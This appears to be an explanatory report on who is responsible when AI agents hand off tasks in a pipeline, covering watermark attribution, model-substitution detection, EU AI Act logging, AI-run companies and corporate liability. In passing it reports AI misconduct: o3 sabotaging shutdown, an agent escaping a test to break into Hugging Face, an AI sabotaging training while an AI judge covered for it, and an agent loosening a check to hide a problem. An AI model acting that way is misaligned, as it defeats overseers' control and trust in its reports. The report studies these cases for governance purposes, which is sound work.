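A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. The method gives each agent a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. A reader would not notice the difference, but an auditor with a register of the keys can score each stretch of about 64 tokens against every key. The agent whose key scores highest probably wrote that stretch, and a change in the highest-scoring key from one stretch to the next probably marks a handoff.

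In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini, given only the text, assigned 19% to 32% correctly. The hidden signals had no clear effect on the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school maths problems.

The researchers also asked a model which agent had caused each failed run, with and without the agents' names in the log. The model was right in about 54% of cases with the names, 4% without them, and 24% when the names were missing but the hidden signals had first been used to recover who wrote what. So the signals helped, but much less than an ordinary log with names would have.

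Each agent's developer or operator has to agree in advance to add the key while the model is writing. An operator that uses a closed model through its provider's service normally cannot do this. Rewriting the text also weakens the signal. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. The researchers did not test deliberate removal or forgery, and someone in a dispute over $40,000 might well try to make a text look like another party's work.

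All the agents in the team tests ran the same Llama model with different keys, so the method identifies the key, not the model. If a pipeline assigned one key to the "invoice agent" role, and model B took over that role from model A, the signal would not change at the handoff.

The method would be of little use in the invoice example. "New bank details received" is much too short to score reliably. A longer summary might reveal who wrote it, but no hidden signal can recover words the summariser left out.

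### Whether the named model really ran

The model names in the log may be wrong, because the operator usually copies them from the provider's reply and cannot see which model produced it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines *model substitution* as a provider secretly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. If this happened in the invoice example, the company might blame B for an error that a cheaper model had made.

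The best evidence that this happens concerns unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested three of them with a *fingerprint*, a set of questions whose answers help identify a model, and 11 of the 24 model offerings failed. Two of the resellers' versions of GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time and the resellers' versions about 37%.

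A failed fingerprint test does not prove that the reseller cheated. In four of the 11 failures, the fingerprint matched a more expensive model than the customer had ordered, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply. In a controlled test where the researchers knew the true models, the fingerprint wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine offerings and missed 5% of the substitutions.

Even a 3% error rate is too high to justify accusing a reputable provider. If 10 out of 1,000 offerings are fakes, the test would flag nine or ten of them along with about 30 genuine ones, so roughly three out of four accusations would be false.

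For official providers and large hosting companies, there is more evidence of unannounced changes than of fraud. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 offerings from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. They then compared each day's probabilities with the previous day's:

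S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i on the two days, and n is the number of tokens. A sudden jump in S suggests something has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They found none in 19 offerings from OpenAI. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring of one model would cost 14 cents a year.

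This method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software around the old one, and it works only where the provider returns probabilities. Providers did so for 23% of the offerings that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two would not give details. Still, an operator whose monitor detected a jump the day before the bad payment would know what to ask its provider.

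Other tests are hard to use against a closed provider. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's answers with those of an authentic copy of the model, which the tester has to run. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for providers that use a substitute model for only some answers, which is harder to detect because honest providers also change settings that affect how a model writes. All these tests examine answers to new questions, so they can't establish which model handled a particular invoice last month.

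To show which model produced an answer, the provider would have to attach some kind of proof to it. A mathematical proof is possible in principle but slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, plus about 23 days of preparation. Special hardware can instead certify which program it is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) predicts that regulators will be able to require this within two to three years, but found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that, even with this hardware, the customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider.

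*AEX* (2026) proposes signed records of the requests and answers that pass through each company on the way to the model. These records don't prove which model ran, but they are easier to produce than such proof and may be nearly as useful for settling who should pay. A provider that signs "model B, version 2" can't later say that the request went elsewhere, and if the statement is false, the provider has to explain why.

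### What the law requires

The *EU AI Act* requires some of these records. Under Article 12, systems the Act classifies as high-risk must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and "substantial modification", monitor the system after release, and monitor its operation.

Articles 19 and 26 cover who keeps the logs. According to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, the provider keeps the logs under its control, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, keeps them for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for the provider. "Provider" here means the company that supplies the whole high-risk system. For a pipeline like the one in the invoice example, that would usually be whoever built the pipeline, not the developers of models A, B and C. An operator that built its own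 pipeline would have both duties.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in July in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logging duty will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 19 and 26, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

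Paying suppliers is not one of the uses in Annex III, so even after 2027, these articles would probably not require the company in the invoice example to log anything.

The duties are also vague about model switches in high-risk systems. *Record keeping*, a guide to Article 12, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The article's third paragraph lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. That list includes the time of each use and the people who checked the result, but not the model version, the reason for a switch or the text the receiving model got.

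A regulator could argue that nobody can trace a system's behaviour without knowing which model was running. But a fallback the supplier planned from the start would probably not count as a "substantial modification", since under the Act the term covers only changes the supplier did not foresee in its original assessment. Six months may also be too short, because a false permission could sit in shared memory for longer than that before a model acted on it.

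### Objections to relying on records

The operator usually holds the records and may be the party at fault. Signatures alone do not solve this problem, because an operator that controls both the log and the signing key can rewrite an entry, recalculate all the later hashes and sign the result. To guard against that, the logging software can send the latest hash every hour to an outsider, such as the company's auditor or insurer. A rewritten log would then no longer match the outsider's hash.

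An operator can still leave something out of its log from the start, but other companies have records of the same events. The provider bills for each request, the vendor of the orchestration layer may have the summary, and the bank has the time of the payment. If the provider billed for three requests and the operator's log contains two, the investigator knows that something is missing. Combining these partial records into one account is harder, and *Auditable Agents* lists this among the unsolved research problems.

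Detailed records also expose private data. An exact copy of what B received could include a supplier's account number, an employee's name and other messages in the same conversation. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to reconcile this with detailed logs. A company can reduce the conflict by putting only a hash in the log and keeping the text in a separate store, with tighter access and an earlier deletion date. Once it deletes the text, the hash can only confirm a copy that somebody else has kept. Removing individual details can also destroy evidence. By the proposition about missing fields, deleting the name of the person who confirmed an account can make it impossible to check whether the confirmation rule was followed.

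Even a complete record does not settle who was at fault. The "responsible" part of Nian and colleagues' verdict lists the chain of components and people that passed the task along, but not what each of them had a duty to do.

But the log does establish facts that matter for blame, including what each party knew. A record of what C saw shows whether C could have noticed the warning, and a dated test report might prove that the vendor knew its summaries lost details. Chen and colleagues found that complete traces also help investigators identify the failing step. Without such records, the outcome may depend on the quality of each party's lawyers.

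### A sample handoff record

This invented record covers the handoff from model A to model B and fills in details that the example leaves open. The payment and the approval would have their own records, which would link back to this one. The orchestration layer can fill in most of the fields automatically, but model A has to enter its doubt in a separate field. The software could then compare that field with the text for model B and stop the handoff if the text omitted the doubt.

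| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Handoff | Number 0417, June 3, 2026, 10:42 |
| Sender | Model A, version 3.1, according to its provider's signed reply |
| Receiver | Model B, version 2.0, according to its provider's signed reply |
| Reason for the switch | Model A overloaded; the operator turned on this fallback on March 12 |
| Text given to the receiver | "New bank details received"; full copy in a restricted store, hash in this log |
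| Author of the summary | The vendor's summariser, running model D, version 1.4 |
| Instructions to the summariser | Version 7: "Summarise in under 30 words" |
| Parent of the summary | Note 5512 by model A: "new bank details received, not yet confirmed" |
| Source of the note | Email 9043; nobody has verified the sender |
| Who can open the note | Model A only |
| Open doubts | New bank details; confirmed by: nobody |
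| Permissions | Model B may prepare payments up to $50,000 but may not release them |
| Required approvals | Model C for every payment; an employee above $50,000 |
| Rule on changed bank details | None; the head of accounts last reviewed the rules on January 15 |
| Protection | Signed and linked to record 0416; the company's auditor received the hash at 11:00 |

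## Whether a model or a pipeline can itself be responsible

A record can show that model B prepared the payment, but not whether B can be responsible for it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that no language model can be, because these models write by sampling one token after another. The paper holds that this rules out the agency that moral responsibility requires, although people can still judge the output right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about what agency is, so the question is hard to settle. A more practical argument, which avoids this dispute, concerns what anyone could do to B now.

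### Whether a penalty can reach a model

1. To hold something responsible is to blame or penalise it, and the blame or penalty has to reach the thing that acted.
2. The instance that acted has ended.
3. The weights still exist, but countless unrelated runs use them.
4. Replacing the model costs it nothing that anyone can show it cares about.
5. So blame or a penalty cannot reach the model that acted, and it is pointless to hold it responsible.

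Someone can be at fault even when blame can't reach them. An auditor can conclude, for example, that a bookkeeper who died last year was at fault for a missing payment. So the argument doesn't show that B was not at fault. But finding B at fault doesn't help a company that wants compensation or deterrence, because the bookkeeper left an estate and once had a career to protect, and B has neither.

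The end of an instance is also less final than a death. If the orchestration layer saved everything in B's context, it could resume the run a month later by loading the same text into the same weights. A penalty may also deter an instance that will end before the penalty takes effect. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents pursue goals and change course when something makes a goal harder to reach. Suppose B's goal is to get suppliers paid, and its instructions warn that a payment to a fraudster will freeze the payments budget for a week. B might then hold the invoice, although its own run would end before the freeze.

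Penalising the weights may be fair to the unrelated runs if they share the same fault or the same goal. If B's carelessness about changed bank details comes from its training, retraining corrects it in every run. Arbel and colleagues use identical twins to explain when it makes sense to treat copies as one agent. In their example, Betty misbehaves and her twin Anna always gets the blame. If Betty is indifferent to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, only punishing both will work. Copies of a model that all pursue the same result would be like the twins who share a goal.

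Some evidence suggests that models can act as if shutdown were bad for them. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Some models also resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. But o3 is now an old model, and these differences may only reflect sensitivity to wording.

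DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, replies that most deployed AI systems have no lasting preferences about themselves. A model often retains nothing from earlier calls unless developers add a memory. DeBardeleben also distinguishes penalties from repairs. Dismissing an employee is a penalty because it changes the future of the person who acted, but retraining B only repairs a product.

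The premise about penalties is therefore the strongest part of the argument. Nobody told B that a bad payment would have consequences, so the prospect of a penalty could not have influenced it. But operators could build pipelines differently, so this does not prove that penalties could never work.

### Which thing acted

A penalty also has to apply to something specific, and "model B" can mean several things. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. Each tree is an individual in the sense that the others stay up if someone cuts it down, but the whole grove is also an individual because the trees share their roots and genes.

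The table compares five candidates for the thing that acted. A *persona* is the character and role that training and instructions give a model. The last column uses a variant of the invoice example in which B is the next version of A and has the same name.

| Candidate | In the invoice example | If B is a newer version of A |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A and B are two agents | Still two agents, though B may share A's faults |
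| Instance | B's run prepared the payment and has ended | The same, since the shared name makes no difference |
| Conversation | The summary probably breaks it, so B starts a new one | One agent, but only if B gets the full transcript |
| Persona | One agent if both work as the company's "invoice assistant" | Probably one agent |
| Pipeline | One agent, which includes the summariser and C | One agent |

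Weights are the right thing to repair, and the instance matters for working out what B knew. But the summariser dropped the warning, so blaming the weights or instances of A or B would miss that omission.

A conversation can continue when the model changes, but it is only text, so it cannot pay compensation to anyone. The same earlier turns can also lead to different results when a different model takes over, as Khraishi and colleagues found.

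A persona is a poor guide to what has changed, though it may be what customers recognise most easily. If the newer version tells the company "I should have confirmed those details", it is apologising for work done by different weights. Kulveit compares a character moved to a new model to a *tulku*, a Tibetan lama recognised in childhood as the reincarnation of an earlier one. People treat the child as the same person, which may shape the child's sense of self. Similarly, a company might reasonably expect the new version to keep the old one's commitments, but it should not assume that the two make the same mistakes.

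Only the pipeline contains the whole error and clearly still exists after one model replaces another. But it is unclear what counts as part of the pipeline, and it owns nothing that could pay for the loss. If we include the operator's settings, the missing confirmation rule is also one of the pipeline's faults, and the pipeline then looks much like a department of the company.

### Thin and thick identity

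Arbel and colleagues begin their paper with an invented case set in 2030. A user asks an AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and works with models from other companies, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the instances no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection.

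The case raises two separate identity problems. *Thin identity* ties an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. *Thick identity* identifies a lasting AI agent with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the agent whose behaviour it is supposed to change.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, because the humans behind an AI may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Even a careful owner cannot foresee or watch every decision an AI makes. They compare the AI to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. If the law could penalise only Walmart, it would do nothing to deter the employee, who is best able to prevent the killings.

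Thin identity is easy to establish in the invoice example because the pipeline ran on the company's own account. Thick identity is harder to establish because it depends on whether A, B and C shared a goal. If all three were trying to pay only genuine invoices, we might treat them as one agent. But C's training may have rewarded it for approving anything that looked complete, in which case its goal conflicted with A's caution. An investigator would have to infer the models' goals from their behaviour, and two models can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

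Model switches also raise a version of the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship once all its planks have been replaced over time. If an operator replaced A this month, C next month and the summariser after that, it would be hard to say when the original agent ceased to exist.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues try to avoid the puzzle by proposing a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or *A-corp*, owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

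Each A-corp would have a digital certificate to prove that an action was its own. An AI manager would hold the main secret key and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check these permissions against a public registry and refuse any action that exceeded them.

Anything an AI did with valid credentials would legally be the A-corp's act. The A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that one of its AIs had exceeded its role, because the law would not recognise that AI as a separate agent. A handoff would therefore not change who was liable. If B had valid authority to make the $40,000 payment, the payment would legally be the A-corp's act, whichever model had started the task. The signatures would also show who gave B that authority.

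The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues would make exceptions, for example where owners gave the A-corp too little money to cover likely harms or ordered the wrongdoing themselves. They are also willing to drop the limit on liability if it works badly.

They expect coherent agents to emerge because an AI needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve almost any goal. The A-corp would hold those resources and lose some whenever it had to pay damages, so the AI manager would have an incentive to share broad powers only with AIs that had the same goals. In one example, the manager is trying to book a flight to Istanbul and another instance wants to send the same traveller to Copenhagen. The manager might let that instance research cars to the airport, then give it more authority as trust grows.

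Managers would sometimes choose badly. An A-corp whose AIs worked against each other would waste its money until it could no longer buy computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be those that pursue coherent goals, whatever models they contain.

The invoice example shows how much this depends on who chooses the models. As an A-corp, the pipeline would have lost its own $40,000 and would still owe the supplier, so it would be penalized without a lawsuit. But if a router picked B because it was cheap, no AI manager checked whether B shared the manager's goals. B would also need to know about the possible loss and have a goal that the loss would harm. Otherwise, the only corrective would be that badly run A-corps gradually fail, and they might harm many outsiders first.

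Arbel and colleagues concede another difficulty in a footnote. If the AIs' goals differ from the owner's, the owner has little reason to let them spend the company's money on their own goals, and could withdraw the money and close the company. The less the AIs stand to gain from the money, the less a fine would deter them.

### Objections to AI-run companies

One objection is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain. Arbel and colleagues answer that their proposal requires only behaviour that responds to incentives, and that even *E. coli* bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. This is a good reply to the objection, but it does not show that models respond reliably to *legal* penalties. Their evidence for that is an online simulation in which readers can change the penalties and watch what models do, which is weaker than a controlled experiment.

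Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough power to pursue harmful goals, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. Proponents of A-corps reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, in ways that are harder to see. They argue that a lawful way to gain resources would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that benefit from the legal order would help defend that order. They accept that this would not fully solve the problem.

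A-corps might also come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues suggest taxing them and sharing out the money, and point out that voters could keep AI out of critical sectors. But both measures would work only if governments were still strong enough to tax and restrict A-corps, and part of the objection is that they might not be.

Other legal scholars reject the idea more broadly. According to Arbel and colleagues, Lynn LoPucki wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because such businesses would mostly be useful for crime. Maarten Herbosch argues that AI agents need too much human help to justify legal status, but this objection is weaker now that agents can work for hours without help.

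The public debate has focused on Argentina, where the government sent Congress a bill on May 29, 2026 to allow companies run by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal status would give such companies an all-purpose key to financial, economic and political systems, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. President Javier Milei replied that legal status would make them easier to regulate, as reported in the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. In September, experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) feared that the bill would let people escape responsibility. However, a human would still have to answer for the company's debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still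 can't do without humans* (2026).

In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib partly agree with the critics. The bill would make a company pay for harm its AI agents cause, but it has no registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might not know which company to sue. They argue that adding these would answer Harari's objection. These measures would reduce anonymity, but a properly registered company can still have too much power.

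### Whether a pipeline can be a group agent

A company can keep its identity while its staff change, so perhaps a pipeline can do the same when its models change. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent roughly as a system that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) notes that their own example is a simple robot, and many AI systems seem to meet this low standard.

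List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility are that the agent faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and has access to the relevant evidence, and has enough control to choose between them. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argues that organised groups which qualify as moral agents can be responsible over and above their members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he tentatively extends the view to AI systems. The table applies the conditions to the invoice pipeline, which is fairly typical.

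| Condition | Does the pipeline meet it? |
|---|---|
| Agency | Yes, in the weak sense: it keeps records, has the goal of paying invoices and acts on both |
| Morally significant choice | Yes: a wrong payment could cause a serious loss |
| Ability to judge the options | Partly: its models can write that a payment would be wrong, but this judgement may not affect what the pipeline does |
| Access to the evidence | Partly: A's note contained the doubt, but B may have had no way to read it |
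| Control | Partly: C could refuse the payment, but only the operator could add a confirmation rule |

A pipeline differs from a company mainly in its limited control over how it works. After a loss, a company's managers can meet and change its procedures, but a typical pipeline depends on its operator to change them. If the purpose of blame is to make a party reform, we should blame the operator.

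A pipeline could keep its identity through a change of models if its rules, records and goals stayed the same. A confirmation rule in the orchestration layer would still apply after B replaced A. But if the only protection was A's tendency to flag doubts, it would disappear with A. Models also supply most of a pipeline's judgement, and an operator can replace them all in an afternoon, whereas a company rarely replaces its whole staff at once.

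An operator could test this by running the same set of doubtful invoices through the pipeline before and after a switch of models. If the pipeline held the same invoices for similar reasons, there would be a good case for calling it the same agent. If it began paying half of them, the shared name would be little reason to call it the same agent.

According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, List also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or an agreement transfers liability to cover any gap. The paper objects that requiring moral AI is too strict, because there are other ways to check an AI's quality. It adds that a transfer agreement fills a gap in responsibility only if there is already a separate reason to hold the group responsible.

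### The case for holding only people and firms responsible

The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, holds that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among *human beings* when AI causes harm. The claim that AI is not conscious is not enough to support this view. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that companies, trusts and states have legal status without consciousness. Opponents of giving AI systems duties therefore have to explain why doing so would be useless or harmful.

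One explanation is what DeBardeleben calls *accountability asymmetry*. An AI agent rescuing a failed physics simulation might loosen a numerical check so that the simulation finishes, even though this hides a real problem. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk their career, but when an AI agent does it, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

DeBardeleben makes the same point about the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Saying the model "went rogue" misplaces the responsibility, because OpenAI had told the system to look for ways to break into software, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

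Fining the company after an accident is still not enough, because a fine does not prevent a particular bad action. DeBardeleben therefore wants operators to limit what AI agents can do, make their actions reversible, and have a different process review those actions. A second model acting as reviewer is not necessarily independent. In a simulated test by Anthropic, one AI sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge declined to report it because it shared the objection.

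*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) also argues that making each agent behave well is not enough. It proposes that AI moderators supervise routine work while people handle ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases. A system can therefore need rules that apply to it as a whole without being a responsible agent itself.

The main disagreement is about incentives. DeBardeleben warns that an AI with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its mistakes. A-corps would rely on a similar interest, because their AIs would need to value keeping the company's resources. Arbel and colleagues think that capable AIs will seek resources in any case, so it is better to bring that behavior under the law.

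### What each side would have to show

Supporters of A-corps would have to show that penalties on shared resources change what models do, even when a model expects to hand over its task before the penalty arrives. Researchers could test this by running the invoice pipeline many times under each of three conditions, with no warning, with a warning that bad payments will shrink its budget, and with a plain instruction to confirm new accounts. If the instruction worked as well as the warning, an A-corp would add little in cases like this. They should also count how often models try to hide mistakes, since a penalty might encourage this.

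People who would hold only humans and firms responsible have to show that somebody could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost, and that the victim could find them and make them pay. This is easy in the invoice example, because the company is known and a phone call would probably have prevented the loss. It is harder when an agent does something that no careful operator could have foreseen, or when its operator has disappeared. An A-corp with its own money could help the victim in such cases, but operators who plan to disappear are unlikely to register one voluntarily. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require registration eventually, and to make businesses check an AI agent's credentials before dealing with it.

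## What corporate liability doctrine says about divided knowledge and action

The people who finish a task at a company are often not the ones who started it. One employee takes an order, another ships the goods, and a third sends the bill after the first has left the company. Judges and legislatures have therefore developed *rules of attribution*, which determine whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. Courts can apply these rules without deciding whether a company is a moral agent.

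In the original invoice example, the company lost its own money, so others had little to sue it over. Suppose instead that it pays bills for clients and that the $40,000 belonged to one of them. Suppose also that the company built and runs the whole pipeline itself, which leaves aside liability shared among firms.

It is usually easy to show that a company did something, but courts have more trouble with what it knew or intended. The *Corporate Criminal Liability Options Paper* (2022) by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, points out that some acts belong to the company itself. When a shop assistant sells a product, the shop sells it too. Similarly, a payment from the company's account is the company's payment, whichever model prepared it.

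In *Meridian*, a New Zealand case that the Privy Council in London decided in 1995, a company's chief investment officer bought shares for the company without telling the directors. The law required a buyer to give notice as soon as it knew that it had become a major shareholder. Lord Hoffmann asked whose knowledge was meant to count as the company's under that law. The court found that the officer's did, so the company had broken the law. An employee's knowledge may therefore count as the company's under one law but not another.

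### Liability for what employees do

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. American lawyers often call this *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer".

The US Supreme Court extended the idea to crimes in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Managers at the railroad had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The railroad objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The court upheld the conviction because the company had given these managers authority over its rates and had profited from what they did. It also thought that the government could not control such rebates effectively if companies were immune.

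Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime committed by any employee, however junior, who acted within the scope of the job and meant to benefit the company. A policy against the crime is no defence. The Law Commission decided against this rule for England and Wales, partly because it would make a company with a thorough compliance programme as guilty as one without. Dutch law also allows broad corporate liability, but courts consider, among other factors, whether the company could have prevented the crime.

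English civil law holds employers liable for their employees' wrongs more readily than English criminal law does. Since *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), civil courts have asked whether the wrong was closely enough connected with the employee's job to make it fair to hold the employer liable. An employer can be liable even for a wrong it would never have authorised. The Law Commission explains the difference by saying that civil liability is meant to spread risk and compensate people, whereas a criminal conviction expresses condemnation.

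Victims do not always have to identify the careless employee. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a man was left with a useless hand after hospital treatment for two stiff fingers. He could not show whether the surgeon, another doctor or the nurses had made the mistake. The Court of Appeal held the hospital liable because the hospital was responsible for all of them and could not show that they had taken proper care.

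If A, B and C were clerks, the client could use the same argument. It would not matter which clerk had been careless, as long as at least one had. But if every clerk had acted reasonably on the information available, no employee would have committed a wrong for which the company could be liable. The client would then have to show that the company itself had been careless, for example by having no confirmation rule.

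### The directing mind and the senior manager

To decide whether a company was guilty, English criminal law traditionally looked for a guilty person near the top of the company. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), decided by the House of Lords. A poster at a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at 2 shillings and 11 pence. After the discounted packets sold out, an assistant filled the shelf with packets at the normal price, a shilling more, and told nobody. The shop manager wrote "All special offers O.K." in the daily record without checking the shelf. A pensioner then had to pay the full price.

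Tesco had a defence if the offence was another person's fault and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. The magistrates found that Tesco had trained and supervised the manager properly. The House of Lords decided that the manager was "another person", because only people who directed the company, such as its board, counted as the company itself. Lord Reid observed that a company must "act through living persons, though not always one or the same person". What a company did through a director therefore still counts as the company's act after that director resigns.

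This rule made large companies harder to convict, because their top managers knew less about each decision. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) gives this as a reason for reform. One or two directors may oversee everything in a small firm, but prosecutors struggled to find anyone in a large firm who met the test.

Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a company now also commits any offence that a *senior manager* commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. According to *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, a senior manager is someone who, whatever their job title, has a significant role in deciding how to run all or a substantial part of the organisation, or in running it. The rule applies to conduct after June 29, 2026 and replaces a 2023 version that covered only economic crimes.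 The older directing-mind rule still exists alongside it, according to an article on Mondaq.

The new rule is stricter than the American one about motive, because the manager need not have meant to benefit the company. A manager who steals from the company could in theory make it guilty of fraud against itself. The rule is more lenient about rank, since a junior employee's crime is not enough to make the company guilty. As in the US, good procedures are no defence. According to Slaughter and May, prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version by May 2026.

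Section 250 is hard to apply to a pipeline because a senior manager has to be an individual. A model would not qualify even if it decided every payment in the accounts department. If the head of accounts knew that the pipeline was paying unconfirmed accounts and told clients otherwise, the company could be guilty of the manager's fraud. A prosecutor could not rely on section 250 if nobody in management knew, even though the client lost the same amount. Cases with no guilty manager will become more common as companies leave more decisions to models.

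### A bad culture or a bad system

By contrast, Australia's federal Criminal Code has since 1995 let prosecutors use a company's *corporate culture* to prove that it authorised an offence. The Code defines this culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, and it can be that of a single department. Prosecutors must show either that the culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

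This rule suits a pipeline because it concerns the company's practices. Suppose the accounts department told its summariser to keep notes under 30 words, rewarded staff for paying invoices the same day, and ignored complaints about lost warnings. A court could examine all of this without deciding whether B or C made the worse mistake.

Australian prosecutors have hardly used the culture rule. According to the Law Commission, Australia's law reform body found only one case in more than twenty years that considered it, and the judge in that case ordered an acquittal. In another case, a judge held that a company could not be dishonest under these provisions, because they cover only intention, knowledge and recklessness. In 2020, the law reform body recommended that the government amend or remove the culture rule.

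The legal scholar Elise Bant has proposed a more precise test, called *systems intentionality*. A jury may infer that somebody who throws a stone hard at a window meant to break it. Bant would likewise let a jury infer a company's intention from what its system was likely to produce. If a company bases its advertisements on figures that are often wrong, and never checks those figures, this is evidence that it meant to mislead. One rogue employee would not be enough, because the fault has to come from the system.

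The Law Commission finds the idea attractive and notes that it could cover automated decisions. But when a jury draws this inference about a person, it is trying to work out what that person was thinking, whereas with a company it would be inferring a goal that perhaps no human there had. The test also needs a separate account of what the company knew, because most offences require knowledge of particular facts, and running a system does not show that the company had that knowledge.

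For a pipeline, much would depend on how often it made the mistake. If summaries lost one warning in 100,000 and the company had no reason to expect it, the inference would be absurd. If the company knew that summaries lost one in ten and continued because checks were expensive, a jury could reasonably conclude that it had accepted the lost warnings, though it would still be doubtful that it had *intended* them.

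### Adding up what employees know

*Collective knowledge* is the rule that deals most directly with cases where each employee knows only part of what matters. It treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit.

US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough went to the same branch and handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. The teller gave him the total in cash, which was always more than $10,000. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, after it received a subpoena.

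The jury acquitted McDonough and two head tellers of the charges it considered, but convicted the bank on 31 counts. The trial judge had told the jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all." The bank objected that this would allow a conviction merely for poor internal communications.

The First Circuit rejected the objection. Companies divide work and information into small parts, and the court held that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of those parts. Otherwise, a company could avoid knowing something by making sure that no single employee had all the information.

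The rule fits the invoice example closely:

| | Had the doubt about the account | Had the decision to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | No |
| Summariser | Yes, but dropped it | No |
| Model B | No | Yes |
| Model C | Only if it saw A's note | Yes |
| Company, if we add these up | Yes | Yes |

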